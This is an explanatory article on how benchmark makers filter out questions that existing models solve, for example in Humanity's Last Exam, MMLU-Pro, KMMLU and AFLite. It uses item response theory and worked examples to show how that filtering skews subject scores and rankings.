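# How model-based difficulty filtering biases capability benchmarks across subdomains

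## How benchmark makers use models to remove easy questions

Model-based difficulty filtering is a way to build hard tests for artificial intelligence. The makers of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, collect more questions than they need, run one or more existing AI models on them, and discard those the models answer correctly. The remaining questions become the published test. Several well-known hard benchmarks for language models, including Humanity's Last Exam, were built this way. Which questions remain depends on the filtering models' strengths and weaknesses, which differ by subject. A later model's scores in chemistry and law may therefore partly reflect how good the filtering models were at those subjects.

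Papers use different names for some of the terms defined here. An *item* is one question or task, scored right or wrong. The *candidate pool* is all the items written or collected before any are discarded, and the *retained items* are those that remain afterwards. The *filter model* is the model whose answers determine which items are discarded; papers also call it the reference model or the adversary. A *subdomain* is a subject or skill area within a benchmark, such as chemistry within a science test.

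### Saturation and what filtering gains

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. An item that every model solves adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help distinguish the models. If a test has 100 items and all current models solve the same 90, only the other ten can make their scores differ.

Benchmarks become saturated as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to the highest level observed and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. Its saturation index is exp(-R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap of half a standard error gives an index of 0.78, which the paper classes as high saturation, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. Nearly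 half of the 60 language-model benchmarks examined were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often than newer ones.

Model scores on a hard benchmark can rise quickly. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test that experts with PhDs wrote to be hard. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test was released in November 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. It gives this rise as a reason to build a new benchmark.

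Filtering restores headroom immediately because the new test starts from items that at least one strong model got wrong. It also saves money, since nobody has to pay experts to review items that current models solve easily. There is some evidence that the discarded items are uninformative about frontier models. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks over document archives, tested two strong models that had played no part in the filtering on 102 of its discarded tasks. They solved 92% and 95% of these, compared with 59% and 50% of the retained tasks.

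### One filter model or a panel

The simplest rule is to give each candidate question to one model once and discard it if the model answers correctly. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates questions that require a model to look up facts and then calculate with them, uses one filter model, gpt-oss-120b, but in two stages. The paper later re-ran the filter with a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, and 78.8% of the retained questions survived that filter too. It concludes that the choice of filter model only sets how hard the test is. That seems a little too strong, because if only the model's strength mattered, the weaker model would not have removed any questions that the stronger one had kept, and it removed about a fifth of them.

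A benchmark maker who uses several filter models has to decide how many of them must fail a question for it to be kept. This choice can greatly affect how many questions remain. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, the makers generated 2,200 candidate questions and ran Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1 on them. They passed to human reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four models answered correctly. Of these, 610 were solved by exactly two models, 256 by exactly one and 147 by none, so requiring every model to fail would have left 147 questions to review instead of 1,013.

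Other makers are far more lenient. *AGORA* removes a task only if all three panel models solve it, and *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, discards a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer it correctly. Adding models to the panel makes this kind of filter looser, because one failure is enough to keep an item, whereas it makes the filter stricter if all models must fail. Readers therefore can't judge how strict a filter is if they know only that it used a panel of frontier models.

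### Writing until the model fails

Both kinds of filter above select from a pool of existing questions. In another approach, called model-in-the-loop or adversarial data collection, people write questions while watching the model's answers. In *Beat the AI* (2020), an early example from reading comprehension, annotators could submit only questions that the model got wrong.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a short passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A paid writer received a passage and a target label, and wrote a sentence to match. The filter model then classified the sentence, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later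 rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked whether the writer's label was correct, and a third broke ties. The average number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second, for which the researchers used stronger models.

Rewriting easy questions selects more aggressively than discarding them. A writer who gets immediate feedback can learn what confuses a particular model and produce more of it, so the finished questions may exploit that model's weaknesses more often than any set of questions written without the model would. The makers also have no unfiltered pool for comparison unless they keep every failed attempt.

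Two OpenAI benchmarks used very different rules. One of them, SimpleQA, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact rule. The person writing a question saw answers from four OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the writer had to produce a new question. A question that three models answered correctly could therefore go in if the fourth got it wrong, but a question that all four declined to answer could not. For most of the collection, the four models were GPT-4 versions with different release dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the older GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions and make the test more useful for small models. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions,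 partly to correct an imbalance between topics.

FrontierScience has two parts, each with its own rule for filtering out easy questions. For the Olympiad part, former science-olympiad medallists and coaches wrote short-answer problems, and any problem that an internal OpenAI model answered correctly counted as invalid until its writer changed it. The Research part consists of open-ended problems that graders mark on a ten-point scale, and the team discarded or heavily modified any problem on which a model scored highly. Wang and colleagues do not name the internal models or say how many there were, but they do state that they expect the benchmark to be biased against those models relative to others, which is more than most benchmark makers disclose.

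### AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, differs in that the filter model never answers the questions itself. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WinoGrande* for a large test of commonsense reasoning, in which each item is a sentence with a blank and two candidate words to fill it. They worried that people who write thousands of such sentences leave accidental clues. For example, in a sentence about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored the blocks because he found them *exciting*, the positive word points to the balls, so a model can pick the right answer without understanding the sentence.

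The algorithm looks for items that a very simple classifier can solve from such clues. With the settings used for WinoGrande, the steps are these:

1. Train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of the roughly 53,000 items, and drop those 6,000 from the dataset. Use the trained model to convert each of the other 47,000 items into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. Pick 10,000 items at random and fit a linear classifier that predicts the correct option from the representation alone. Apply it to all the items outside that sample. Do this 64 times with fresh random samples.
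3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. Only predictions from classifiers that had not trained on the item count.
4. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 items, or when no more than 10,000 remain.

This left 12,282 items. Before filtering, the representations of items whose answer was the first option were easy to tell apart from those whose answer was the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of the difference between the two groups, fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after filtering, while deleting items at random left it at 2.51.

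*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to other datasets. On SNLI, an older collection of natural language inference items, filtering cut model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high. The drop alone does not prove that the deleted items contained shortcuts, since deleting items that were simply easy would also lower scores. Training results are better evidence. Models trained on the third of SNLI left after filtering did better on several sets of trick sentences than models trained on all of it, in one case 46% against 28%, although they did slightly worse on a few other tests.

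Filtering does not keep a benchmark hard permanently. When WinoGrande was released, the best system scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a later system scored 91.2%, but argues that this happened without much progress in commonsense reasoning.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the main case in what follows, combines a strict panel with rewriting by the question writers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in over a hundred subjects. A $500,000 prize pool offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

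Question writers had to test each question on the filter models before submitting it. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview, which cannot read images. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, adds that GPT-4o also judged whether the models' answers were right.

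The rule then depended on the format. A question with an exact answer, such as a number or a name, passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could have one correct model answer and still pass, to allow for a lucky guess. If six models each guess blindly and independently on a question with five options, all six will be wrong 26% of the time, and at most one will be right 66% of the time. Without the allowance, roughly three in four such questions would have failed the filter by luck. About 24% of the published questions are multiple-choice.

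The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models with a question, which produced about 13,000 submissions. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave feedback and helped the question writers refine their work, which narrowed the submissions to 6,000 candidates. After a further round of approval by organisers and experts, the makers released 2,500 questions as the public set and held back others as a private set.

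The figure of 70,000 in the first step counts attempts, and one question may account for several of them, so the models did not necessarily solve 57,000 distinct questions. The guidelines encouraged question writers to alter a question, for example by changing the number of options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The filter did not guarantee that the models on the panel would score zero, and they later got a few percent of the finished set right. It also did not guarantee that the official answers were correct, and reviewers did not fully check them.

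### The item response curve

To compare such rules, and to work out later what they do to scores, one formula is enough. It comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human examinations. It gives the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(ability - difficulty)))

*Ability* describes the model and *difficulty* the item. Both lie on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The item's *discrimination*, *a*, sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or 73%, on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% on an item of difficulty 2. With a = 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. The formula contains only one ability per model, so it implies that two models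 of equal ability have the same chance on every item, whether the item concerns chemistry or law, which is not quite true of real models.

The table below applies the curve to four filter rules, under the assumptions that a = 1 and that the filter models have equal ability and fail independently. The easy item's difficulty is 2.2 units below the models' ability, the medium item's is equal to it, and the hard item's is 2.2 units above it, so each model has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance, respectively, of answering correctly.

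| The item stays if | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single model fails once | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| at least one of four models fails | 34% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| at least two of four models fail | 5% | 69% | 99.6% |
| all six of six models fail | 0.0001% | 1.6% | 53% |

The second row resembles the rule for SimpleQA, the third the rule for *ARCH-B*, and the last the rule for text-only exact-answer questions in HLE. The strictest rule removes almost all items of medium difficulty and nearly half of those that each model would solve only one time in ten. In practice, models tend to fail the same items, so the rules differ less than these figures suggest, but their order is the same.

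### Selection bias

Selection bias is a systematic error that occurs when a case's chance of entering a sample depends on what the sample is meant to measure. Here the sample is the set of retained items, and it is meant to measure how well models answer. Suppose a pool has 60 easy and 40 hard items, and a new model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for a score of 66%. A filter model then removes 50 of the easy items and 5 of the hard ones, without regard to how the new model would have done on them. The same new model scores 43% on the 45 that remain. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) write a score as the accuracy at each level of difficulty times the share of items at that level, summed over all levels. Filtering changes the shares. It may also change which items remain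 within a level, for instance by removing those that suit one family of models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that the result could be unduly hard for one class of models and not for others. A lower score does no harm if every reader takes it as a score on deliberately hard items. It misleads when people read it as a measure of ability in the whole field, or when the filter has removed a larger share of items from one subject than from another. A benchmark ten times as large, built with the same filter, would have the same bias.

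## How filtering shifts scores between subdomains

Filter models are rarely equally good at every subject. The filter model solves most of the candidate items in its strong subjects, so few remain and nearly all of them are hard, while its weak subjects keep many items, including some fairly easy ones. A later model that is equally good at two subjects will therefore score higher in the one where the filter model was weaker. The filter rule alone produces this difference, and the item response curve gives a rough idea of how large it can be.

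### A worked example

Take the simplest rule, with one filter model and one attempt per item. An item then survives with probability 1 - P(filter model right). With a = 1, this is:

P(item survives) = 1 / (1 + exp(filter model's ability - difficulty))

Suppose subdomains A and B each have 1,000 candidate items, a third of them at difficulty -2, a third at 0 and a third at 2. The filter model has an ability of 2 in A and 0 in B. A new model has an ability of 2 in both. The table gives the expected number of items that remain after filtering, rounded to whole items.

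| Difficulty | Candidates in each subdomain | Retained in A | Retained in B | New model's chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 333 | 6 | 40 | 98.2% |
| 0 | 333 | 40 | 167 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 333 | 167 | 294 | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 212 | 500 | 78.8% on either pool |

Subdomain B made up half of the candidate pool but makes up 70% of the finished test. The hardest items are 78% of the retained items in A and 59% of those in B. The new model would have scored 78.8% in each subdomain before filtering, but it scores 58.5% on the retained items in A and 66.5% on those in B. Anyone who reads the published scores as a profile of the model's abilities will think it is eight points better at B.

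Filtering can also reverse which subject a model scores higher in. Suppose another model has an ability of 2 in A and 1.7 in B. On the full pools, it scores 78.8% in A and 74.9% in B. On the retained items, it scores 58.5% in A and 60.9% in B. With these numbers, the same reversal happens to any model with an ability of 2 in A and between about 1.57 and 2 in B, so filtering can hide a true lead of up to 5.6 percentage points.

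The size of the shift depends on the rule. The next table repeats the calculation for the new model of ability 2 under two panel rules. As before, it assumes that all the filter models have the same abilities and fail independently, which makes the strict rule look more extreme than it is.

| The item stays if | Retained in A | Retained in B | B's share of the test | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
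| at least one of four models fails | 469 | 779 | 62% | 63.2% | 73.5% |
| a single model fails once | 212 | 500 | 70% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| all six of six models fail | 5 | 161 | 97% | 50.0% | 51.2% |

A stricter rule shifts the balance of subdomains much further, and the strictest one removes almost all of subdomain A. But the gap between the two scores shrinks, because almost only the hardest items remain in either subdomain. This happens partly because the pool has only three levels of difficulty. If it contained still harder items, the strict rule would keep separating A from B.

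### Subject weights

Filtering affects the scores in this example in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. It changes how much each subject counts in the overall average and how hard the items are within each subject, and it turns the score into a comparison with the filter model.

The change in weights matters most for models with uneven abilities. For example, a model with an ability of 2 in A and 0 in B would average 64.4% on the full pool, as would a model with the reverse. If the weights changed to 30% for A and 70% for B while the items stayed the same, the first model would average 58.6% and the second 70.2%, even though neither model's abilities had changed.

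Differences of this size occur in real benchmarks. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 graduate-level questions in 13 disciplines, but two thirds of the questions come from just two, science and engineering. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 55.2% of all questions right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 48.2%. When each discipline counts equally, o3-mini averages 48.3% and Claude 53.2%. Both comparisons use the same answers, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the weighting.

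*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) studied the effect of composition more generally by comparing results on test sets sampled in different ways. A model's accuracy varied between sampling methods by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 points in Korean. In more than half of the comparisons between two methods, the model's ranks differed significantly. These test sets were not filtered by difficulty, so the results show only that changing the mix of items can shift scores and ranks this much.

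### Difficulty within each subject

The change in difficulty usually moves scores more than the change in weights. The model with abilities of 2 and 1.7 averages 76.8% on the full pool. Changing the weights to 30 and 70 lowers this to 76.1%, and then replacing the pool's items with the harder, retained ones lowers it further to 60.2%.

Filtering raises difficulty more in A than in B, because the filter model was good enough in A to remove most of the medium items as well as the easy ones. The scores of 58.5% in A and 66.5% in B therefore come from two tests of different difficulty, though they are reported as if they came from one. A uniform rise in difficulty would not have affected the comparison, since the scores in both subjects would have fallen together.

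### Distance from the filter model

The filter model got every retained item wrong at least once, so a score on those items is the share of its mistakes that a new model avoids. If both models always give the same answer to the same item, the following holds exactly:

score on retained items = (new model's accuracy on the pool - share of the pool both models solve) / (1 - filter model's accuracy on the pool)

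If the new model also solves everything the filter model solved, its score on the retained items is (new accuracy - filter accuracy) / (1 - filter accuracy). Suppose the filter model solves 80% of a chemistry pool and 40% of a law pool, and a new model solves 90% of each. The new model scores 50% on the retained chemistry items and 83% on the retained law items. A different model that solves 90% of the chemistry pool but only 70% of the law pool scores 50% on both, so it looks equally strong in the two subjects. Its scores are equal because it solves the same fraction of the items the filter model missed in each subject.

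This is a sensible measure of how far models have progressed since the filter model, but a poor guide to which subject a model is better at. The filter model's own score is even less informative. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the passages from reading-comprehension questions and dropped every question that at least two of three screening models could still answer. The screening models' scores without the passage are therefore low by construction, so the paper excludes those models from its results for that source.

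A low score for the filter model also doesn't show that the items are hard for other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions to stop models from picking the right option with the question hidden. Filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on this test, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. The paper also found signs that other models' scores dropped more on the surviving items when their blind guesses resembled Haiku's. It calls this finding tentative because it rests on twelve data points, one of which accounts for most of the relationship.

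Phang and colleagues found that when they filtered a dataset with one of the models under comparison, that model usually fell several places in the rankings and never rose. But on the hardest sets, nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change their order, and some of the movement in the rankings was noise.

### When the bias disappears, and what quotas fix

Filtering introduces no bias between two subjects if the filter model is equally able in both and their candidate items have the same spread of difficulty. The filter then removes the same share of items at each difficulty level in both subjects, and a new model that is equally good at both gets equal scores. A filter model with equal ability in maths and history will still remove more history items if the history pool is easier. Under the same curve, filtering also preserves the order of a model's subject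 scores, but it can change the gap between them. If the filter model had an ability of 2 in both A and B, the model with abilities of 2 and 1.7 would score 58.5% and 52.0% on the retained items, a gap of 6.5 points compared with 3.9 on the full pools.

One precaution is a quota, a fixed or maximum number of items per subject. Equal quotas restore equal weights, which can largely correct the overall average. With equal numbers of retained items from A and B, the two specialists would average 44.6% and 43.9%, close to their tie on the full pool. Reporting the plain average of the subject scores achieves the same thing without discarding any items.

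Quotas don't change how difficult the retained items are within a subject. If the makers draw 200 items at random from each retained set, the model with an ability of 2 in both subjects still scores 58.5% in A and 66.5% in B, give or take sampling error. Writing more items for A doesn't help either. About 2,350 candidates would yield 500 survivors, but the extra survivors would be just as hard as the first 212. To correct the subject scores, the makers must also balance difficulty, for example by weighting items.

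Capping the number of questions per subject corrects imbalance less than equal quotas do, because a cap cannot restore a subject that lost most of its questions to the filter. *R-Bench* (2025), a graduate-level reasoning test, dropped questions on which a reasoning model used fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning, treating them as easy, and then capped each subject at 50 questions. The language part has 1,094 questions in over 100 subjects, or about ten per subject, so the cap trims the largest subjects and leaves the many small ones unchanged.

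### Removals by subject in MMLU

A direct test of the derivation would compare the same models' scores in each subject on the full candidate pool and on the retained items, with nothing else changed. There is very little evidence of this kind. Counts of the items removed from each subject are a little easier to find, and they test one part of the argument, that filters remove very different shares of different subjects.

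The fullest counts come from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor. They merged the subjects into 14 disciplines and gave the questions to eight small models: four versions of Llama 2, two of Yi-6B, and one each of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They then removed the 5,886 of 13,937 questions (42%) that more than four models answered correctly.

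*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), by a different team, filtered MMLU with seven larger open models, none of which was on the MMLU-Pro panel. It classed questions as easy if all seven models answered them correctly with more than 80% confidence, and removed a random 90% of them. It also removed questions that all seven could answer from the options alone, and half of each group of near-duplicates. Overall, it cut MMLU by 43%, mostly by removing easy questions.

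The table shows both sets of removals. For SMART, we grouped the 57 subjects into MMLU-Pro's disciplines and added up the counts. The discipline totals agree to within 5%. Philosophy has no SMART figure because SMART deleted one large ethics subject for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

| Discipline | Candidates | Removed by MMLU-Pro | Share removed | Share removed by SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
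| Business | 437 | 263 | 60% | 56% |
| History | 930 | 526 | 57% | 57% |
| Other | 2,340 | 1,301 | 56% | 52% |
| Psychology | 1,145 | 624 | 54% | 55% |
| Biology | 454 | 225 | 50% | 55% |
| Health | 1,562 | 681 | 44% | 42% |
| Philosophy | 2,012 | 764 | 38% | – |
| Engineering | 145 | 55 | 38% | 26% |
| Economics | 742 | 275 | 37% | 40% |
| Law | 1,763 | 623 | 35% | 18% |
| Computer science | 412 | 127 | 31% | 32% |
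| Physics | 629 | 169 | 27% | 28% |
| Chemistry | 303 | 81 | 27% | 22% |
| Maths | 1,063 | 172 | 16% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro's filter removed business questions at almost four times the rate of maths questions. Before filtering, the pool had slightly more maths questions than history questions, 1,063 to 930. Afterwards it had more than twice as many, 891 to 404, and maths' share of all questions had risen from 7.6% to 11.1%.

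The reason for the uneven removals is less clear. Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the high removal rates in business, history and psychology to relatively simple questions. The filter models might instead have been unusually bad at maths. In the item response curve, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so removal counts cannot show which explanation is correct. Two panels with no model in common agreed closely, which suggests a general cause, either the questions themselves or strengths shared by most language models of that period. Law and engineering are exceptions, where the choice of models or the difference between the rules clearly mattered.

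The counts also don't show how filtering affected the scores. After filtering, the MMLU-Pro team added thousands of questions from other sources, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and had experts remove faulty items. As a result, 93% of the published engineering questions come from a website of worked problems, and the philosophy questions fell from 1,248 after the filter to 499. GPT-4o scored 79% in psychology, where the filter had removed 54% of the questions, 76% in maths, where it had removed 16%, and 51% in law, where it had removed 35%. These scores have no simple relationship to the removal rates, but too much else changed for them to confirm or refute the derivation.

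SuperGPQA gives weaker evidence of the same kind. It collected a similar number of reference books for each of 285 subfields, but more science and engineering questions passed its quality and difficulty checks. It presents this imbalance as a natural outcome of the process. Because it does not report removals by subject or separate the two kinds of check, the difficulty filter's share of the imbalance cannot be determined. SuperGPQA classes 43% of the retained science questions as hard, compared with 0.4% in history. If weak filter models were the only cause of the imbalance, the retained science questions would tend to be easier than the rest, so the science pool was probably harder from the start.

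### Stable rankings and stable topics

There is also evidence that filtering does little harm. The SMART paper ranked 29 models on MMLU before and after filtering and found a Kendall's tau of 0.978, which means that only about one pair of models in a hundred changed order. Anyone who only wants to know which models are better overall can probably use the filtered version.

That result is compatible with large shifts between subjects. The models ranged from 52% to 84% on the full test, and differences that large would persist under almost any change in the mix of questions. A model's overall rank also doesn't show whether it is better at law than at chemistry, and the team did not report rankings by subject. The filtering rule was also lenient, since it removed a question as easy only if none of the seven answers was wrong or hesitant.

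*STaD* (2026), which presents a method for finding gaps in models' skills, concludes on too little evidence that its filtering was semantically unbiased. Its filter was not designed to remove easy questions. The paper sorted the questions of three datasets into 40 clusters by meaning and compared the size of each cluster before and after filtering. The correlations were all above 0.67, but a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the new cluster sizes unexplained. Even a much higher correlation would prove little, because large topics usually remain large after losing many questions. In MMLU-Pro, the numbers of questions per discipline before and after filtering correlate at 0.94, although the filter removed anywhere from 16% to 60% of a discipline's questions.

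### Scores before and after filtering in KMMLU

*KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly testing how filtering shifts scores between subdomains. It collects 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams in 45 subjects. A subset, KMMLU-Hard, contains 4,104 questions that at least one of four models had failed: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver. The subset is spread fairly evenly over the subjects, with 23 to 100 questions in each, so their weights could not change much. The paper gives scores on the full set and the subset for three models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

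| Model | STEM | Applied science | Humanities and social science | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Chat, full test | 47.6% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat, Hard | 24.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| HyperCLOVA X, full test | 50.8% | 48.7% | 59.7% | 54.4% | 53.4% |
| HyperCLOVA X, Hard | 14.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% | 18.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, full test | 44.6% | 42.1% | 40.5% | 42.6% | 42.5% |
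| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hard | 22.4% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 21.3% | 21.1% |

Although Qwen-72B-Chat took no part in the filtering, humanities and social science went from its best category on the full test to its worst on the hard subset. The derivation predicts this because the two strongest filter models, GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X, both scored highest in this category, so filtering should have left the hardest questions there. The even spread over subjects did not prevent the reversal. HyperCLOVA X went from six points above Qwen to more than five points below it, as expected for a model used in the filtering.

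This result is tentative, partly because most scores on the hard subset are below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. Models could also lose marks by replying with something other than one of the four letters. Smaller Qwen models scored as low as 9% in humanities on the full test, which suggests that this happened. Subject profiles on the hard subset also depend heavily on how the models answer. Humanities was GPT-4 Turbo's best subject when it answered directly, at 33%, but when it wrote out its reasoning it scored 20% in humanities and 35% in applied science.

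The published rule, which removes a question only if all four models solve it, does not fit the scores either. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 40.5% of the humanities questions, so the rule could remove at most that many. HyperCLOVA X solved 59.7%. Even if the rule removed the full 40.5% and HyperCLOVA X had solved all of those, it would still get about 32% of the remaining questions right, yet it scored 20.6%. Either the real selection was stricter than the paper describes, or the models gave different answers when the team chose the questions. It would be unfair to blame Son and colleagues, who were trying to make a cheaper test rather than study selection effects. But the best available before-and-after comparison relies on one outside model and a filter whose exact rule is uncertain.

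### When a model rewrites the questions

Some indirect evidence comes from benchmarks edited by models. In *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rephrase MMLU questions without changing their meaning, a common way to prevent models from answering from memory. Each model then rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that the official answer was still right for the new wording. They calculated a consensus-error rate for each subject, which rises when all four models rate the answer as no longer correct.

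The error rate was higher in subjects where the rephrasing model had lower accuracy. The correlations between accuracy and error rate ranged from -0.38 for Yi-1.5-34B to -0.47 for Mistral Large. The researchers call this data bias, meaning that a model that helps to make a test does its worst work in the domains where it is weakest. When they replaced rephrasing with mechanical edits, such as shuffling the options, the correlations rose to between 0.07 and 0.16, and none was more than barely significant at the 5% level. This makes it less likely that the negative correlations arose because the models, which were also the judges, judged badly in subjects they did not understand.

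The experiment tested rewriting rather than the removal of easy questions, so it supports the general premise that a model's uneven abilities can pass into a benchmark it helps to build, but it doesn't measure how far filtering shifts a score. Some of Chen and colleagues' algebra does apply to filtering. If a benchmark already misstates ability by ε and a new procedure adds an error Δ, the expected squared error becomes the average of (ε + Δ)², which includes twice the covariance of the two. New errors in the same direction as the old ones make the squared error much larger, while those in the opposite direction can cancel the old ones. This matters because the candidate pool can itself misstate ability. If its history questions were far too easy to begin with, a filter that removes most of them may leave a fairer test of history than the pool was.

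## Chance failures, lasting failures and the penalty on the filter model

The reason a filter model gets an item wrong affects how that item changes later scores. Sometimes the reason is chance. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that usually answers a question correctly can get it wrong on the one attempt used for filtering. Such a failure is weak evidence that the same model, or another, will get the item wrong on the next attempt.

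Other failures are lasting: the model would fail again on most further attempts. Many of these occur on items that are hard for every model of similar strength, which the item response curve already allows for. The rest come from *item-by-model interaction*, a lasting tendency of one model to do better or worse on an item than its ability and the item's difficulty predict. For example, a strong model may misread a chemical notation that weaker models handle well. If the filter retains an item for this reason, the item lowers the filter model's score every time that model is retested, and it may lower the scores of related models too. The worked examples so far included ability, difficulty and chance but no interactions, so they could not show this penalty.

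### How chance failures affect a re-test

Suppose the filter model has a fixed success rate *p* on each item, and that *p* varies between items according to a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b-1), and its mean is a/(a + b). An item survives *k* independent failed attempts with probability (1-p)^k. Multiplying the density by this probability gives the distribution of the retained items:

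p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b-1) × (1-p)^k = p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b+k-1)

The right-hand side is the density of Beta(a, b + k) up to a constant factor, so the average success rate on the retained items is a/(a + b + k). If the pool follows Beta(2, 2), where about four fifths of the items have success rates between 20% and 80%, the average falls from 50% to 40% after one failed attempt and to 25% after four.

The filter model's recorded score on these items is 0%, because it failed every attempt that the filter counted. On a fresh run, it would score 40% or 25%, an effect called regression to the mean. Anyone who uses the recorded 0% as the baseline could credit a new model with 40 points of progress even if it is no better than the filter model. A fairer baseline is the filter model's score on a fresh run of the finished test.

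The size of the drop depends on how consistently the model answers. All three pools in this table have an average success rate of 50%:

| Success rates in the pool | After one failed attempt | After four failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(20, 20): similar for every item | 48.8% | 45.5% |
| Beta(2, 2): widely spread | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1): mostly close to 0% or 100% | 8.3% | 2.4% |

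In the first pool, nearly all failures are chance, so filtering discards half the items without making the test much harder. In the last pool, nearly all are lasting. For a single attempt there is also a rule that doesn't depend on the Beta distribution:

score on a re-test = score on the pool × (1 - r)

Here *r* is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same item. The score doesn't fall if the two results are independent (*r* = 0), and it falls to zero if the model always repeats its first result (*r* = 1). For Beta(2, 2), *r* is 0.2.

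Filtering can also shift a subject profile when the filter model's consistency differs between subjects. Suppose the filter model solves half of the items in both history and maths, but its consistency matches the first row of the table in history and the last row in maths. One attempt per item removes about half of each subject. A model with the same success rates as the filter model would then score 48.8% in history and 8.3% in maths, although it is equally accurate in the two full pools. The number of items removed would not reveal this gap.

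### Re-testing the filter models of Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports how several of the models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) scored when they were run again on the finished test. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The paper attributes these nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers, since a model may guess right in one run and wrong in another. Accuracy was higher on multiple-choice questions than on exact-answer ones, as one would expect if guessing played a part. HLE deliberately keeps questions that models sometimes guess right instead of filtering more aggressively.

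Guessing could account for most of these points. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options. If all of them had exactly five, a model that guessed at random on these and got everything else wrong would score 4.8% on average. Three of the four filter models scored less than that. This suggests that they repeatedly chose some of the same wrong options instead of guessing at random.

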